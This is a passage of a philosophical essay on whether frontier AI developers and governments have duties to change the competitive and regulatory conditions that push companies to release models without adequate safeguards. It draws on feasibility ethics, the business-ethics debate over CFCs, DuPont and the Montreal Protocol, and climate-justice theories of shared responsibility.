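# Duties to change the competitive and institutional conditions that stand in the way of safe AI

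## The question, and the ideas it rests on

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general AI models. They compete for customers, researchers, investment and a technical lead, and some of their leaders think this competition limits how careful they can be. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators. If they are right, do developers, governments and regulators have a moral duty to change the competition and the rules so that careful development becomes feasible? Philosophers have worked on the general form of this question for decades, mostly in relation to poverty, climate change and social justice.

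In a typical case, a developer has trained a new model and concludes that it needs a safeguard before release, such as computer security good enough to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the model. The safeguard would take a year to build. Rival companies have similar models almost ready and show no sign of waiting. The developer expects that if it alone waits, it will lose customers and staff, and therefore any say in how the technology develops, so it releases the model without the safeguard. Anthropic (2026) described a real version of this problem when it rewrote its safety policy and warned that some of the strongest protections might be impossible "without collective action".

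The developer in this story gives up safe deployment, which means releasing or using an AI system only when there is good evidence that its risk of serious harm is acceptably low. A company under pressure can accept a higher risk, or settle for weaker evidence that the risk is low.

### Competitive pressure and the collective action problem

Competitive pressure is the loss of money, staff, influence or lead that a developer expects if it is more careful than its rivals. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, an OpenAI paper that predates the present commercial race, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) traced how this pressure lowers spending on safety. Testing a system and studying its likely effects on society take money and time. The time matters more where the first company to market gains most, because that company can lock in customers and take the scarce chips,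 data and researchers. Suppose two developers are level, and each could spend six more months on testing. If one skips the testing, it moves six months ahead, which gives the other a reason to skip it too. If both skip it, they are level again, but with more dangerous products than either wanted.

This is a collective action problem, a situation in which each does best by not cooperating, though all would be better off if all cooperated. An older definition, which the political theorist Jon Elster derived from Thomas Schelling, required that each party gain by holding out regardless of what the others do. Askell and colleagues required only that each gain by holding out given what it expects the others to do. Under the older definition, a trustworthy promise from rivals doesn't solve the problem, because each company would still gain by cheating. Somebody has to change the payoffs, for instance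 with fines. Under the weaker definition, it can be enough to change what the companies expect of each other, and an inspection scheme might do that. Expectations can also keep companies racing. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, from UChicago News, describes an economic model in which firms may go on racing even when they expect the race to end badly, because a catastrophe would reach them whether they took part or not.

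The analysis depends on coming first being an advantage, and Askell and colleagues conceded that it may not be. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and wait until the law is clearer. Not every collective action problem is worth solving, either. A price war hurts the companies in it but helps their customers. Antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain competition, in order to preserve that kind of rivalry. A race that erodes safety is different because the harm falls on the public.

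Drug companies also profit from speed, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability, industry rules and market forces have together raised the minimum level of safety. If so, the pressure that AI developers describe comes partly from missing institutions, and people have built such institutions before.

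### What "ought" implies "can" seems to excuse

A familiar principle in ethics is that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. Philosophers dispute its exact form, but most of the debate over feasibility assumes some version of it.

It seems to open a gap when applied to the AI race. A direct duty is a duty to act safely oneself, for example not to release a dangerous model. If no developer can deploy safely while the others race, then no developer has a duty to do so, and none breaches a duty by failing to. It is also hard to blame the developers as a group. *What 'We'?* (Lawford-Smith, 2015) argued that it is a mistake to attribute obligations to uncoordinated groups, even when their members could together achieve some good that none could achieve alone. A disaster could then follow even though everyone had fulfilled their duties.

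But the principle's effect depends on what exactly a developer cannot do. A developer can nearly always leave its own model unreleased. It may be unable, acting alone, to release a safe model *and* keep its place in the market, or to prevent other companies from releasing dangerous ones. The principle cancels, at most, a duty to secure those two results, so the developer still has a duty to hold back its own dangerous model. To reject that duty, it needs a further argument, usually that holding back would require too great a sacrifice, or that a more careless company would take its place.

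The two unreachable results are examples of what may be feasible jointly without being feasible alone. Something is feasible alone if one agent can bring it about whatever others do, and feasible jointly if several can bring it about only together. Lawford-Smith, in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, gives a more exact account. An outcome O is feasible if some agent has an available action A, within the relevant period, that gives the outcome a probability above zero:

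P(O | A) > 0

The agent can be a person or an organised body. Lawford-Smith's example is a vineyard whose grapes will soon spoil. One picker cannot save the harvest, but a fruit-pickers' union can. A crowd of unconnected people who live nearby has enough hands but no way of deciding anything together, so it does not yet count as an agent. Frontier developers are closer to the crowd than to the union. They could jointly achieve safe deployment across the industry, but first they would have to create a way of deciding together, or a government would have to impose the result. Lawford-Smith counts organising a group as an action that an individual can sometimes take, provided at least one other is willing.

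### Impossible, costly, or merely unwelcome

When a company's leaders say "we can't", they may mean that the thing is impossible or expensive, or that they do not expect anyone to do it. Only impossibility cancels a duty under the principle. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's *Political Feasibility*, which began much of the recent debate, therefore proposed two tests, one categorical and one comparative.

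The categorical test rules out whatever conflicts with a hard constraint, such as a law of logic or of nature. Some hard constraints are temporary. A person who knows no Portuguese cannot speak it today, but can enrol in a class. AI security has at least one limit of this temporary kind: Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that judged the highest standard of protection for a model "currently not possible". The comparative test concerns soft constraints, which include economic conditions, political institutions and culture. These lower the chance of success without ruling it out, and they can change. Lawford-Smith writes the degree of feasibility as the probability of the outcome given the best action open to any agent:

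SF(O) = P(O | best A)

Unusually, her account counts other people's unwillingness as a constraint on an agent, but not the agent's own. It is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to let North Koreans leave the country, since he need only decide to, but not very feasible for Australia to take them in, because that depends on him. By the same reasoning, a rival's refusal to slow down constrains a careful developer, but the developer's own reluctance does not. If every developer cites the others' reluctance, each may be pointing to a real constraint, even though the industry as a whole is held back only by its own unwillingness.

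An action can be feasible even if it demands a great sacrifice. Lawford-Smith imagines a man who could stage his wife's favourite opera to save their marriage, which would take all his time and resources. This would be very hard for him but entirely feasible. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, gives a case closer to business. A US senator who votes for a health-care bill against the wishes of voters, donors and party leaders will quite likely lose office, but can still cast the vote. Similarly, a developer that expects to lose market share by waiting can still wait. The loss does matter to what the developer ought to do, and a large enough loss might justify going ahead. But the developer would then have to show how large the loss is and weigh it against the danger to other people, which is much harder than saying that safety was impossible.

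That leaves unwillingness. Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, argued that "can't do" blocks a requirement but "won't do" does not. On his definition, a person can do something if she would tend to succeed were she to try and not give up. He also held that people may be required to act even if they cannot bring themselves to do so. For example, a man who cannot stand to be at a business meeting with a woman is still required not to discriminate.

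Gilabert (2017), in *Justice and Feasibility*, disagrees with Estlund about the extreme cases. He thinks a man whose phobia prevents him from even deciding to brush a spider away from a helpless friend may really be unable to do it, and if so has no duty to. Gilabert thinks Estlund's selfish characters, by contrast, are merely unwilling. Southwood also argues that Estlund's objection fails. Estlund's argument rests on the claim that people who cannot bring themselves to do something may still be able to do it, which he defended against another critic in *Reply to Wiens* (2015). This dispute doesn't have to be settled for the AI case, because a company that finds delay unprofitable resembles the selfish person much more than the phobic one, and its duty stands on either view. Individuals inside the company may have a better excuse. A chief executive whose board would overrule any delay is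 constrained by other people's choices, though for the company as a whole that constraint is its own choice.

Low odds are a weak excuse too, at least when the stakes are high. Gilabert imagines that he must draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled deck on the first attempt to stop a psychopath from killing his son. He plainly has a duty to pick a card, though it would be odd to say he has a duty to draw the jack when his chance is 1 in 52. Similarly, thinking that an agreement among AI developers is unlikely isn't enough to show that someone has no duty to propose one.

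### The duty to change conditions

The proposed way to close the gap is a second kind of duty, a duty to change rules, incentives or agreements so that an act that is not possible now becomes possible. Gilabert calls such duties dynamic, in contrast to ordinary duties to achieve something in present circumstances. They presuppose dynamic power, his term for the ability to affect now what one will be able to do later. His historical example is the workers who first campaigned for the vote and then used it to press for minimum pay, shorter hours and safer workplaces. A dynamic duty may also require an agent to create a power to bind itself. Gilabert notes that there can be dynamic duties to become less powerful, and gives the elimination of nuclear arsenals as a possible case.

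Dynamic duties are also subject to "ought" implies "can". A company cannot pass a law, but it can publish evidence of danger, offer its rivals an agreement, accept outside inspection or support a bill. Its duty extends to such steps but no further. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund conclude that if collective action is the core problem, Anthropic's own logic requires it to push harder for regulation.

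People can also use the hope of better conditions later to justify doing worse now. Gilabert describes a choice between two immediate steps, Q and S. S is better in itself, but the best outcome, R, is reachable only from Q, so Q may be the right choice. A developer that stays at the front of a dangerous race to gain influence over the rules is reasoning this way. Gilabert's warnings about choosing Q apply fairly strongly to such a developer. Q may perpetuate itself and never lead to R, it may sacrifice some people's rights for the benefit of others, and it may carry a serious chance of catastrophe, in which case S could be the better choice.

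The best-known account of why anyone would have such a duty comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. His *A Theory of Justice* (1971) describes a natural duty of justice, natural because it binds people regardless of what they have promised or what positions they hold. It requires them to support and comply with just institutions that exist and apply to them, and to help create just arrangements that do not yet exist, at least when they can do so without sacrificing too much. Rules that protect the public from serious harm are a reasonable candidate for such arrangements, though a reluctant company could argue that helping to create them would require too much sacrifice.

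In *The natural duty of justice in non-ideal circumstances*, Valentini (2021) identifies a deeper weakness. She argues that the more unjust a situation is because people fail to comply, the less Rawls's duty demands, so most of what people owe must rest on beneficence, the duty to help others. The objection matters here because careful developers complain of non-compliance by others. But it is less damaging in their case than in most people's, because a frontier developer makes the product that creates the danger. Apart from beneficence, the ordinary duty not to harm others already gives it a reason to seek conditions in which it can stop creating that danger.

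Silva reports a more practical difficulty raised by the political philosopher David Wiens. Money, political effort and institutional capacity are finite, so two goals that are each attainable may not be attainable together. Silva replies that whether a goal is attainable depends on the means a particular agent has. Congress and the president can reform American health care with far less effort than a group of volunteers who must first persuade them. Similarly, in AI, a legislature can change in one vote a condition that a company could spend years trying to change. The duty-bearer (the person, company, state or other body that has a given duty) may therefore not be the one who claims that safety is unattainable.

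Four questions follow for any case in which somebody makes that plea:

1. What was out of reach, and for whom? The answer should separate what was impossible from what was costly or unwelcome, and a company's own conduct from the conduct of the whole industry.
2. Who could have changed that, and with what means?
3. What did they do? Votes, money, disclosures and offers to rivals are better evidence than statements of concern.
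4. Did they meet the duty to change conditions, refuse it, or use it as an excuse? An agent can meet the duty and still fail, if it made a serious attempt with the means it had. It refuses the duty when it leaves those means unused. It uses the duty as an excuse when it cites the need for collective action to justify its own carelessness and does little to bring that action about.

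## Whether competition excuses a firm: the dispute over multinationals and the ozone layer

Business ethicists were debating this excuse long before AI developers offered it. In 1992 their example was the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers then used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, in refrigerators, air conditioners and foam packaging. A company that stopped making CFCs would have borne the cost alone, while everybody, including its competitors, shared the benefit. In *International Business, Morality, and the Common Good*, Velasquez (1992) concluded, though he found it deplorable, that such a company had no obligation to stop.

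### No enforcer, no obligation

The argument has four steps:

1. Where no power can make everyone keep a rule, nobody has a moral obligation to keep it. Velasquez took this premise from the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who described life without government, the "state of nature", as a war of all against all.
2. Multinational companies are in that condition with respect to global goods, because no international body can force all of them to contribute.
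3. They also compete. A company that pays to protect the ozone layer takes on a cost that its rivals avoid, and it loses ground to them.
4. So a multinational has no obligation to contribute to global goods such as the ozone layer or a stable climate.

Velasquez said the conclusion holds only if the companies do not deal with each other repeatedly and have no effective way to signal that they are reliable. He cited Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation*, which explains how cooperation can benefit selfish parties who expect to meet again, and Robert Frank's *Passions Within Reason*, which explains how people gain by being visibly trustworthy.

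An obvious objection is that countries cooperate all the time without a ruler above them, as the business ethicist Thomas Donaldson had pointed out. Velasquez answered that a few crucial kinds of cooperation can fail even when many others succeed, and he thought multinationals' contributions to the global common good were among those that would fail.

Velasquez's remedy was an international enforcement agency. But if nobody has obligations until an enforcer exists, it is hard to see how anyone could have an obligation to create one. He could urge people to create the agency, but under his opening premise he could not say that a chemical company wronged anybody by obstructing it.

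### What Hobbes asked of people without a government

Hobbes himself held in *Leviathan* (1651) that the rules of peaceful conduct, his "laws of nature", always bind people's consciences and desires, but bind their actions only where they can comply safely. Someone who keeps the rules while nobody else does becomes "prey to others", and Hobbes thought that no rule meant to preserve people could demand that. But even when others break the rules, a person must still want peace and seek it wherever there is hope of getting it.

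Hobbes also refused the excuse to someone whose partner in an agreement has already kept their side of it. That person no longer risks being the only one to comply. If two AI developers agreed to delay their next models and one had already done so, the other could not excuse itself by saying it was unsure whether its rival would keep its word.

In his notes, Velasquez cites Michael Oakeshott for the view that Hobbes's state of nature contains no moral obligation, A. E. Taylor for the view that it does, and Philip Kain for the suggestion that Hobbes contradicted himself. He adopted Oakeshott's reading, which he took to be the popular one, and followed its implications whether or not Hobbes held it. On Taylor's reading, a CFC producer might have an excuse for carrying on while its rivals did, but none for failing to seek a treaty, because Hobbes's duty to seek peace would still apply. That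 duty is an early version of the duty to change conditions.

The remedy also goes further than Hobbes did. Grewal points out in *The Domestic Analogy Revisited* that Hobbes never proposed a global sovereign, although later theorists extended his reasoning from persons to states and supposed that he should have. Palmer (2001), in *Multinational Corporations and the Social Contract*, treats multinationals as the self-interested agents Hobbes had in mind, and thinks they are harder to govern than people. A company can survive losing all its business in one country, and it can threaten to leave to soften a penalty or change a law. There may be less demanding ways to get the necessary assurance. Palmer suggests that national courts could try a company's local branch for what its other branches did abroad, which would extend enforcement across borders without a world authority.

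### The replies of 1992

Fleming (1992), in *Alternative Approaches and Assumptions*, called Velasquez's conclusion "disturbing" and quoted his plea for "an international authority capable of forcing everyone to contribute toward the global good". Fleming did not think companies needed such an authority before they would behave well. He granted that they act from self-interest, but argued that large multinationals do so in full view of the press and know that customers, employees and investors are watching. If so, companies may lose less by restraint, and more by misconduct, than Velasquez supposed. Public scrutiny works best for harms that people can see and trace to a company. Ozone depletion was slow, invisible and spread over the whole planet, and nobody could trace a case of skin cancer to one producer's refrigerant.

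Another response published that year, *International Business and the Common Good* (1992), sided with Velasquez but made the problem look worse. Multinationals had "increasingly escaped governmental control by playing governments off one another", so that boardrooms in New York, Toronto and Amsterdam were displacing legislatures as centres of power. This observation weakens the excuse, because Velasquez treated the missing enforcer as a fact about the world in which companies operate, whereas companies that play governments off against each other help to keep it missing.

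### An excuse with limits

The more recent *Excusing Corporate Wrongdoing and The State of Nature*, by Silver and Garofalo, gives competition a smaller role. They ask whether competitive pressure could excuse wrongdoing, rather than remove the obligation. Someone with an excuse, unlike someone with a justification, has still done wrong, but it would be unfair to blame them for it. The victims may still be owed something, and Silver and Garofalo think courts could make the company pay compensation.

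The excuse has two conditions. The agent must have no assurance that others will keep the norms that protect it, and breaking a norm must be necessary to prevent a serious setback to its vital interests. Companies can meet the first condition even in a well-run country. The state will stop a rival from blowing up a company's factory but not from ruining the company in a price war, and much regulation exists to preserve that threat. Silver and Garofalo compare the market to a fight to the death that a government stages for entertainment, which can have rules that do nothing to make the fighters safe.

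Most individuals cannot use this excuse. In a country with courts and a welfare state, losing a job does not deprive a manager of the means to a decent life. A threat of dismissal may amount to duress, but that is a separate excuse. The excuse must therefore apply to the company itself, which requires the company to be a moral agent whose survival matters apart from the interests of its staff and shareholders. Few philosophers accept this, even among those who think companies can be morally responsible. Silver and Garofalo leave the question open and continue their argument, partly because a society that designs a ruthlessly competitive market and benefits from its low prices may have lost the standing to blame companies for how they behave in it.

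To keep the excuse from covering everything, they require a company to show that its wrongful conduct was necessary to avoid a net competitive disadvantage, judged by what a reasonable management team could have known. The company has no excuse if such a team would have seen a less harmful strategy that also worked, or if the company could have absorbed the loss and stayed ahead of its competitors.

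One of their own examples shows how demanding this test is. Dermot Gleeson, a former chairman of Allied Irish Banks, told an Irish parliamentary inquiry in 2015 that if the bank had stopped lending during the property bubble, competitors would have taken its customers within a week. He also said that stopping would have damaged the bank less than the crash did. By his own account, restraint would have been better even for the bank, so it can plead competition only by claiming that no reasonable banker could have known this at the time. In AI, the test is hardest on the leading developer, since it is the most able to lose some months and still be ahead.

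The philosopher Gregory Kavka had earlier allowed companies to break a rule defensively, to avoid being the only one that keeps it, but not offensively, to gain on rivals who comply. Joseph Heath, a philosopher of business ethics, objected that in a collective action problem everyone regards their own conduct as defensive and everyone else's as offensive. Silver and Garofalo wanted a standard that others could check, and business scholars study competitive advantage and to some degree measure it. But their test can also excuse a company for breaking a norm first, provided that moving first brings a real advantage and the company has no better way to avoid falling behind. Many people in AI believe that moving first brings a huge advantage, so whether the test excuses an AI company depends almost entirely on whether the company had a better way to keep up.

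Heath added that a company may claim the excuse only if it has lobbied for a system that would have kept it from acting wrongly. Silver and Garofalo agree that companies in industries that regularly exploit such gaps have a duty to lobby for reform, because lobbying is unlikely to cost enough to put a company at a disadvantage. They may underestimate the cost of lobbying for a rule that would hurt the company's own investors. But lobbying usually costs much less than withdrawing a product, so a company can still have a duty to change conditions when it has an excuse for failing its direct duty.

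They end by arguing that the public is responsible too, because people made the market and can change it. If a competitive market is too valuable to give up but predictably leads to harms that companies can excuse by pointing to competition, society ought to repair the damage. If the market's benefits do not justify the harms, there is a case for public ownership, or for a controlled monopoly, which could not use competition as an excuse.

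### Heath's rule against exploiting market failures

Heath's condition about lobbying belongs to a wider theory, the market failures approach. Businesses may try to take away each other's livelihoods, though this would be wrong in ordinary life. Heath writes in one paper that competition licenses more self-interested behaviour but also imposes its own constraints. This behaviour is allowed because competition, under the right conditions, leaves people better off overall. According to Rauterberg's (2016) review of Heath's book *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, it follows that managers should maximise their shareholders' wealth if, and only if, doing so makes society as a whole more efficient.

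A market failure occurs when competition leaves an outcome that could be improved for somebody without making anyone worse off. The usual example is pollution that the polluter does not pay for. Bennett (2022), in *Managerial Discretion, Market Failure and Democracy*, explains Heath's advice as acting *as if* the market were perfectly competitive, which rules out profiting from pollution or from customers' ignorance. Endörfer and Larue (2022), in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, reduce it to the motto "Do not exploit market failures." The approach also covers politics. One of Heath's rules is that companies should not seek tariffs or other protection from competition, and a company with a duty to lobby against a market failure can hardly be free to lobby to preserve it.

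Heath disagrees with Velasquez about what happens to a firm's obligations when others cheat. He accepts that a business would soon disappear if it alone followed all his rules, but he insists that other people's failure to meet an obligation "does not undo the obligation for everyone else". Breaking the rules under pressure may be excusable, but it remains a serious wrong. This argument fits the AI case well. A developer that releases a dangerous model imposes a risk on people who never bought it, without compensating them, and that is a market failure whether or not its rivals do the same.

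The main objection is that a firm may not know which outcome is efficient. Endörfer and Larue imagine a factory that pollutes a river on which its own customers live. The efficient amount of pollution may not be zero, because the customers may prefer cheaper goods and a slightly dirtier river, and the factory has no way of finding out the right amount. Bennett raises a related difficulty about oil cartels. They push the price up, which is a market failure, but the price was already too low because it left out the damage to the climate. If the producers had refused on principle to collude, the result would probably have been worse. An agreement among AI developers to slow down could likewise restrain competition while reducing a danger to the public. Heath replied to an earlier version of this objection that such cases are rare and that pollution and price-fixing are almost always bad.

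Endörfer and Larue propose the more modest rule that companies should not exploit market failures that foreseeably cause significant harm. This rule seems better for AI, because a developer can foresee that releasing a model without adequate safeguards would endanger other people even if it has not calculated the socially ideal level of risk.

### DuPont and the Montreal Protocol

In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that committed industrialised countries to halving their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required them to stop altogether. A reader of Velasquez might not expect this outcome. The treaty took effect in 1989, three years before he published, but he still used the ozone layer as an example of a good to which companies had no obligation to contribute.

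The American chemical company DuPont was the world's dominant producer of CFCs. Smith (1998) divides its conduct into phases. From 1975 to 1986 it led the industry's opposition to further controls, set up an industry group for the purpose and publicly denied that the evidence justified cuts. From 1986 to 1988 it lobbied governments to reach a binding agreement quickly and to make it stronger. In March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs, which went beyond what the treaty then required. An environmental lawyer quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* said the change was late but better than none.

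Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, explain Du Pont's change mainly by money. CFCs were becoming less profitable, promising alternatives were in sight, and an international ban would create a market for newer and more expensive chemicals. They also point to the political effect of the discovery of the ozone hole and to the threat of regulation at home. Greenpeace's harsher account, *Du Pont*, quotes the company telling Congress in 1987 that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". That statement is compatible with Smith's account, because a law that bound only American producers would have helped their foreign competitors, while a treaty would bind everyone.

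The treaty addressed step 3 of Velasquez's argument, the claim that whoever contributes loses ground. Members had to ban imports of CFCs from countries that stayed outside, and later restrictions covered exports and some products that contained CFCs. This kept a country from profiting by staying out and supplying the customers that members had given up. Poorer countries had a different complaint, that rich countries had caused most of the damage and could better afford the substitutes. They received extra time to comply, and in 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to pay the additional costs of switching. China and India, which had held back, joined soon afterwards, and eventually every country did.

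This partly supports Velasquez's remedy. Producers needed assurance that others would be bound, and public authorities had to provide it. But no world authority forced anyone to contribute. National governments used powers they already had at their own borders and over their own companies, and they paid for some of the cooperation they wanted. They also kept returning to negotiations. Falkner (2005) calls the 1987 agreement partial and in many ways unsatisfactory, and credits later developments with transforming it.

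DuPont's record on the four questions is mixed. It could not protect the ozone layer by itself, because other producers would have supplied at least some of its customers. It could have limited its own production, though this would have cost it money, and supported common rules from the start. Instead, it used its influence against such rules for about ten years, and so refused the duty to change conditions. From 1986 it largely met that duty. The profit it expected does not alter this, because a company can do what it ought to do for mixed reasons, but it does limit the lesson for frontier AI developers, who have no obvious equivalent of a substitute chemical that a ban would make more valuable. The threat of domestic regulation is easier to reproduce, since any government with a large AI industry could make it.

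### Whether the provisos hold for AI developers

Velasquez's argument covers companies that do not interact repeatedly and cannot show that they are reliable. It may not cover frontier AI developers, because there are few of them and they release one model after another, watch each other closely and recruit from each other.

The usual model of repeated dealing gives a qualified answer. Suppose two developers choose in each round whether to be careful or to race. Each gets R if both are careful and P if both race, and a developer that races while the other is careful gets T, with T greater than R and R greater than P. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a developer gives to the next round compared with the present one. If each responds to a rival's racing by racing ever after, being careful is worth R / (1 − δ) in total, while breaking ranks is worth T now and P in every later round, or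 T + δP / (1 − δ). Being careful pays as long as

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the future needs to count at least half as much as the present. If racing alone is worth 41 instead of 5, the threshold rises to 0.95. A developer that expects the next model to bring a decisive and permanent lead is in this position, and it may also think that few rounds remain, which lowers δ. Repetition therefore helps while companies expect to keep competing for years, but it helps much less once they think the contest is about to end, which is a reason to make agreements early.

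A developer can signal its reliability by letting outsiders test its models before release, examine its security and read its internal safety reports. Inspectors can find large data centres, but they will have more trouble detecting a better training method, or a powerful model that a company uses only internally. CFCs were easier to monitor, since a fairly small number of companies made them and governments could count the tonnes. Inspection of AI would be incomplete, but Velasquez's proviso requires that effective signals be *impossible*, and nobody has shown that. Where a proviso fails, his argument no longer excuses a developer, but an obligation to act needs separate grounds, which Heath or Hobbes can supply.

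Developers also have some control over whether effective signals are possible, so a company that turns inspectors away cannot then complain that no company in the industry can prove it is trustworthy.

### Incapacities of one's own making

That complaint would conflict with the familiar rule that people cannot escape a duty by making themselves unable to perform it. Suppose a man has to repay a friend on Friday and gambles the money away on Thursday. Hardly anyone would excuse him because he cannot pay on Friday, although the principle that "ought" implies "can" seems to release him. Some philosophers would say that he still ought to pay, and that the principle does not cover incapacities that people bring on themselves. Others would say that the duty to pay on Friday has lapsed, but that he broke a duty on Thursday by making payment impossible. On both views he is to blame and has to start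 finding the money.

In a position statement on CFCs, DuPont (1986) observed that neither the market nor regulation had provided the incentives needed to commercialise alternatives. That was probably true. But the company had spent the previous decade leading the opposition to regulation, and according to Greenpeace it suspended its research into alternatives once Ronald Reagan took office and the political pressure eased. If alternatives were not ready in 1986, DuPont's own decisions were part of the reason. In the summary of a teaching case, the business school INSEAD (2026) describes nearly two decades of "tergiversation" before the 1988 announcement and asks why the company did not act in the early 1970s.

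An AI developer could create the pressure it later cites as an excuse. It might lobby against a safety law and then cite the absence of one. It might promise investors a pace of growth that leaves no time for testing, or sign contracts for computing power that it can pay for only by releasing models quickly. In each case, the company faces real pressure when it makes a decision about a particular model, but that pressure results from its own earlier choices. Silver and Garofalo make a similar distinction when they deny the excuse to companies that have successfully captured their regulators.

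The rule applies only to incapacities that the company could reasonably have foreseen, so a start-up that borrowed money before anyone understood the risks has more of a defence than one that borrowed afterwards. Responsibility is also often shared, since each developer creates only part of the pressure that all of them feel. And if a company cannot do something now, blaming it for the past will not get the thing done. It can instead be asked to undo the incapacity, for instance by renegotiating its contracts or supporting the law it used to oppose. A company that helped to close off the safe course therefore has a heavier duty to change conditions than one that played no part in closing it.

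### "If we do not, others will"

A developer might answer that if it had stayed out of the race, someone else would have built the same model, perhaps with less care. *Incentives and Ethics*, a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, discusses this as the "replacement excuse", which executives use to justify bribes and athletes use to justify doping. The paper grants that the excuse is logically impeccable for anyone who judges actions only by their results. It also cites theoretical work on conditions under which a perfectly competitive market produces the same outcome whether the people in it are kind or selfish, because no single person's restraint changes anything.

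Frontier AI is not such a market, because it has only a handful of developers and each one's decision changes what the others expect and do. A rival's model also adds to the risk from a company's own model rather than simply replacing it. When a bank turns away a borrower who then gets the same loan from another bank, the refusal may change very little. But if two AI models each independently have a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, releasing both raises the chance to 9.75 per cent, so a developer that withholds its model nearly halves the risk even if its rival goes ahead.

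The argument has a deeper fault, which is that it is "perversely self-fulfilling", as Bradley and Saad (2025) put it in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*. In their example, a company called OpenMind mistreats a conscious digital copy of a human brain and defends itself by saying that less scrupulous rivals would win the market if it took the time to behave ethically. Bradley and Saad reply that companies would promote the very competition they fear if they all reasoned this way, and that the argument would lose much of its force if they all ignored it. The same holds for safety, since some developers race only because they expect others to.

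The reply has less force when a rival would race regardless. If a company or government is determined to build the most powerful system it can, the restraint of others will not dissuade it, and the prediction that it will go ahead is correct. Bradley and Saad concede that the ethics of technological races are "admittedly vexed" and that the self-fulfilling character of the argument may not be decisive. But they add that the leading company, which the others are trying to catch, has a special burden to avoid contributing to such a race.

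A developer that believes it races only because its rivals do can test whether they would slow down too. It can publicly offer to slow down when they do and to let inspectors verify it. If they refuse, the developer loses little, since it carries on as before. If they accept, it was wrong to predict that they would keep racing.

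## Who must act when nobody can succeed alone: arguments from climate change and sweatshops

Any frontier developer could offer to slow down if its rivals do, and a government could propose the same to all of them. Because several agents could take the first step, each can leave it to another. Philosophers have discussed this problem in relation to climate change and sweatshops, where no household can stabilise the climate alone and no shopper alone can raise wages in a foreign factory.

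### Acting oneself and getting others to act

The philosopher Simon Caney used Onora O'Neill's distinction between first-order and second-order responsibilities to analyse climate change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice*, a first-order responsibility is to cut emissions, help people adapt to a warmer climate, or bear the cost of either. A second-order responsibility is to get other people to do these things. A government can do so by enforcing limits, taxing carbon, subsidising clean energy or building cities where people can easily walk to work. Those without such powers can campaign and persuade.

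In AI, a developer's direct duty not to release a dangerous model is first-order, while the duty to change conditions is mostly second-order. A developer can fulfill one duty and fail in the other. A developer that tests its own models carefully may not have tried to get its rivals to test theirs, and supporting a safety bill does not excuse a reckless release.

Agents also have a negative second-order responsibility not to thwart other people's efforts. The encyclopedia's examples of agents accused of breaching it are fossil fuel companies, electric utilities and some labour organisations. Competitive pressure is hard to use as an excuse for breaching this responsibility, because meeting it usually requires little sacrifice. Even if a developer cannot accept a six-month delay, it can nearly always refrain from funding a campaign against safety laws. It may still oppose a badly written bill,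 but if it opposes every binding rule and never proposes a better one, it is probably thwarting the effort.

Caney (2016), in *The Struggle for Climate Justice in a Non-Ideal World*, works out who has which responsibility by starting from what needs doing and then identifying the people who can do it. For example, governments spent $548 billion on fossil fuel subsidies in 2013, about four times what they spent on renewable energy. Economists can explain the harm this does, environmental groups can publicise it, and citizens can press their parties to end it. Other things being equal, people with more power to influence a decision have greater responsibility.

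The same method gives different answers for AI depending on why developers race. If they race because they cannot check each other's conduct, the responsibility falls first on those who could build an inspection system, including governments, chip makers and security researchers. If they race because investors expect rapid growth, it falls more on investors. Caney also stresses timing, since some opportunities pass. It is easier to replace a power station when it is due for renewal, and it may be easier to attach safety conditions to a data centre before it is built.

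### Promoting cooperation or imitating it

Someone who wants to do their part in a cooperative scheme that does not exist could either do what the scheme would have required of them or try to bring it about. Elizabeth Cripps, a political theorist, calls the corresponding duties mimicking and promotional, and thinks the promotional duty generally comes first. A person who cuts their own emissions to a fair level while most others do not contributes very little to a stable climate.

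Cripps (2020), in *Individual Climate Justice Duties*, turns this into a procedure for people who are already willing to act:

1. Work out how the various willing groups could best divide the effort.
2. Find the place in it where one's own skills, position and influence would help most, at a reasonable cost.
3. Adjust for the mistakes that other willing people are likely to make.
4. Change course as the facts change.

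She illustrates it with fifty people stranded on an island before a storm and twenty would-be rescuers on the mainland. One big boat is the best way to fetch them, but in some weather only small boats can make the crossing. If there are enough rescuers, they should prepare both kinds of boat. Someone whose skills suit the big boat should still get a small one ready if everyone else is preparing the big one. Similarly, if every careful AI developer backs a voluntary standard, one of them may do more good by working on a law or a method of inspection.

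Cripps concedes that it is hard to know enough about other people's plans, and that willing people disagree about what is fair. Frontier developers have less excuse for not knowing each other's plans, since they watch each other closely.

Cripps's ranking does not fully apply to developers. Promotion comes first for an individual partly because one person's emissions matter so little, whereas one developer's model could cause a disaster by itself. A developer therefore cannot make up for neglecting its direct duty by campaigning more. Restraint can also promote cooperation. Cripps reports Lawford-Smith's argument that people who cut their own emissions signal that they would accept stricter rules, but that others will believe them only if the cut is a sacrifice. A developer that delays a profitable model gives its rivals better evidence of its willingness to accept such rules than one that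 publishes a statement.

### Responsibility without blame

In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young took her main example from the clothing trade. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an importer, which dealt with an exporter in the Philippines, which hired a contractor, which divided the work among smaller factories and people sewing at home. The retailer had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. The workers often earned less than 6 per cent of the retail price. Firms at each level believed they were operating close to the margin, and small subcontractors often nearly went bankrupt.

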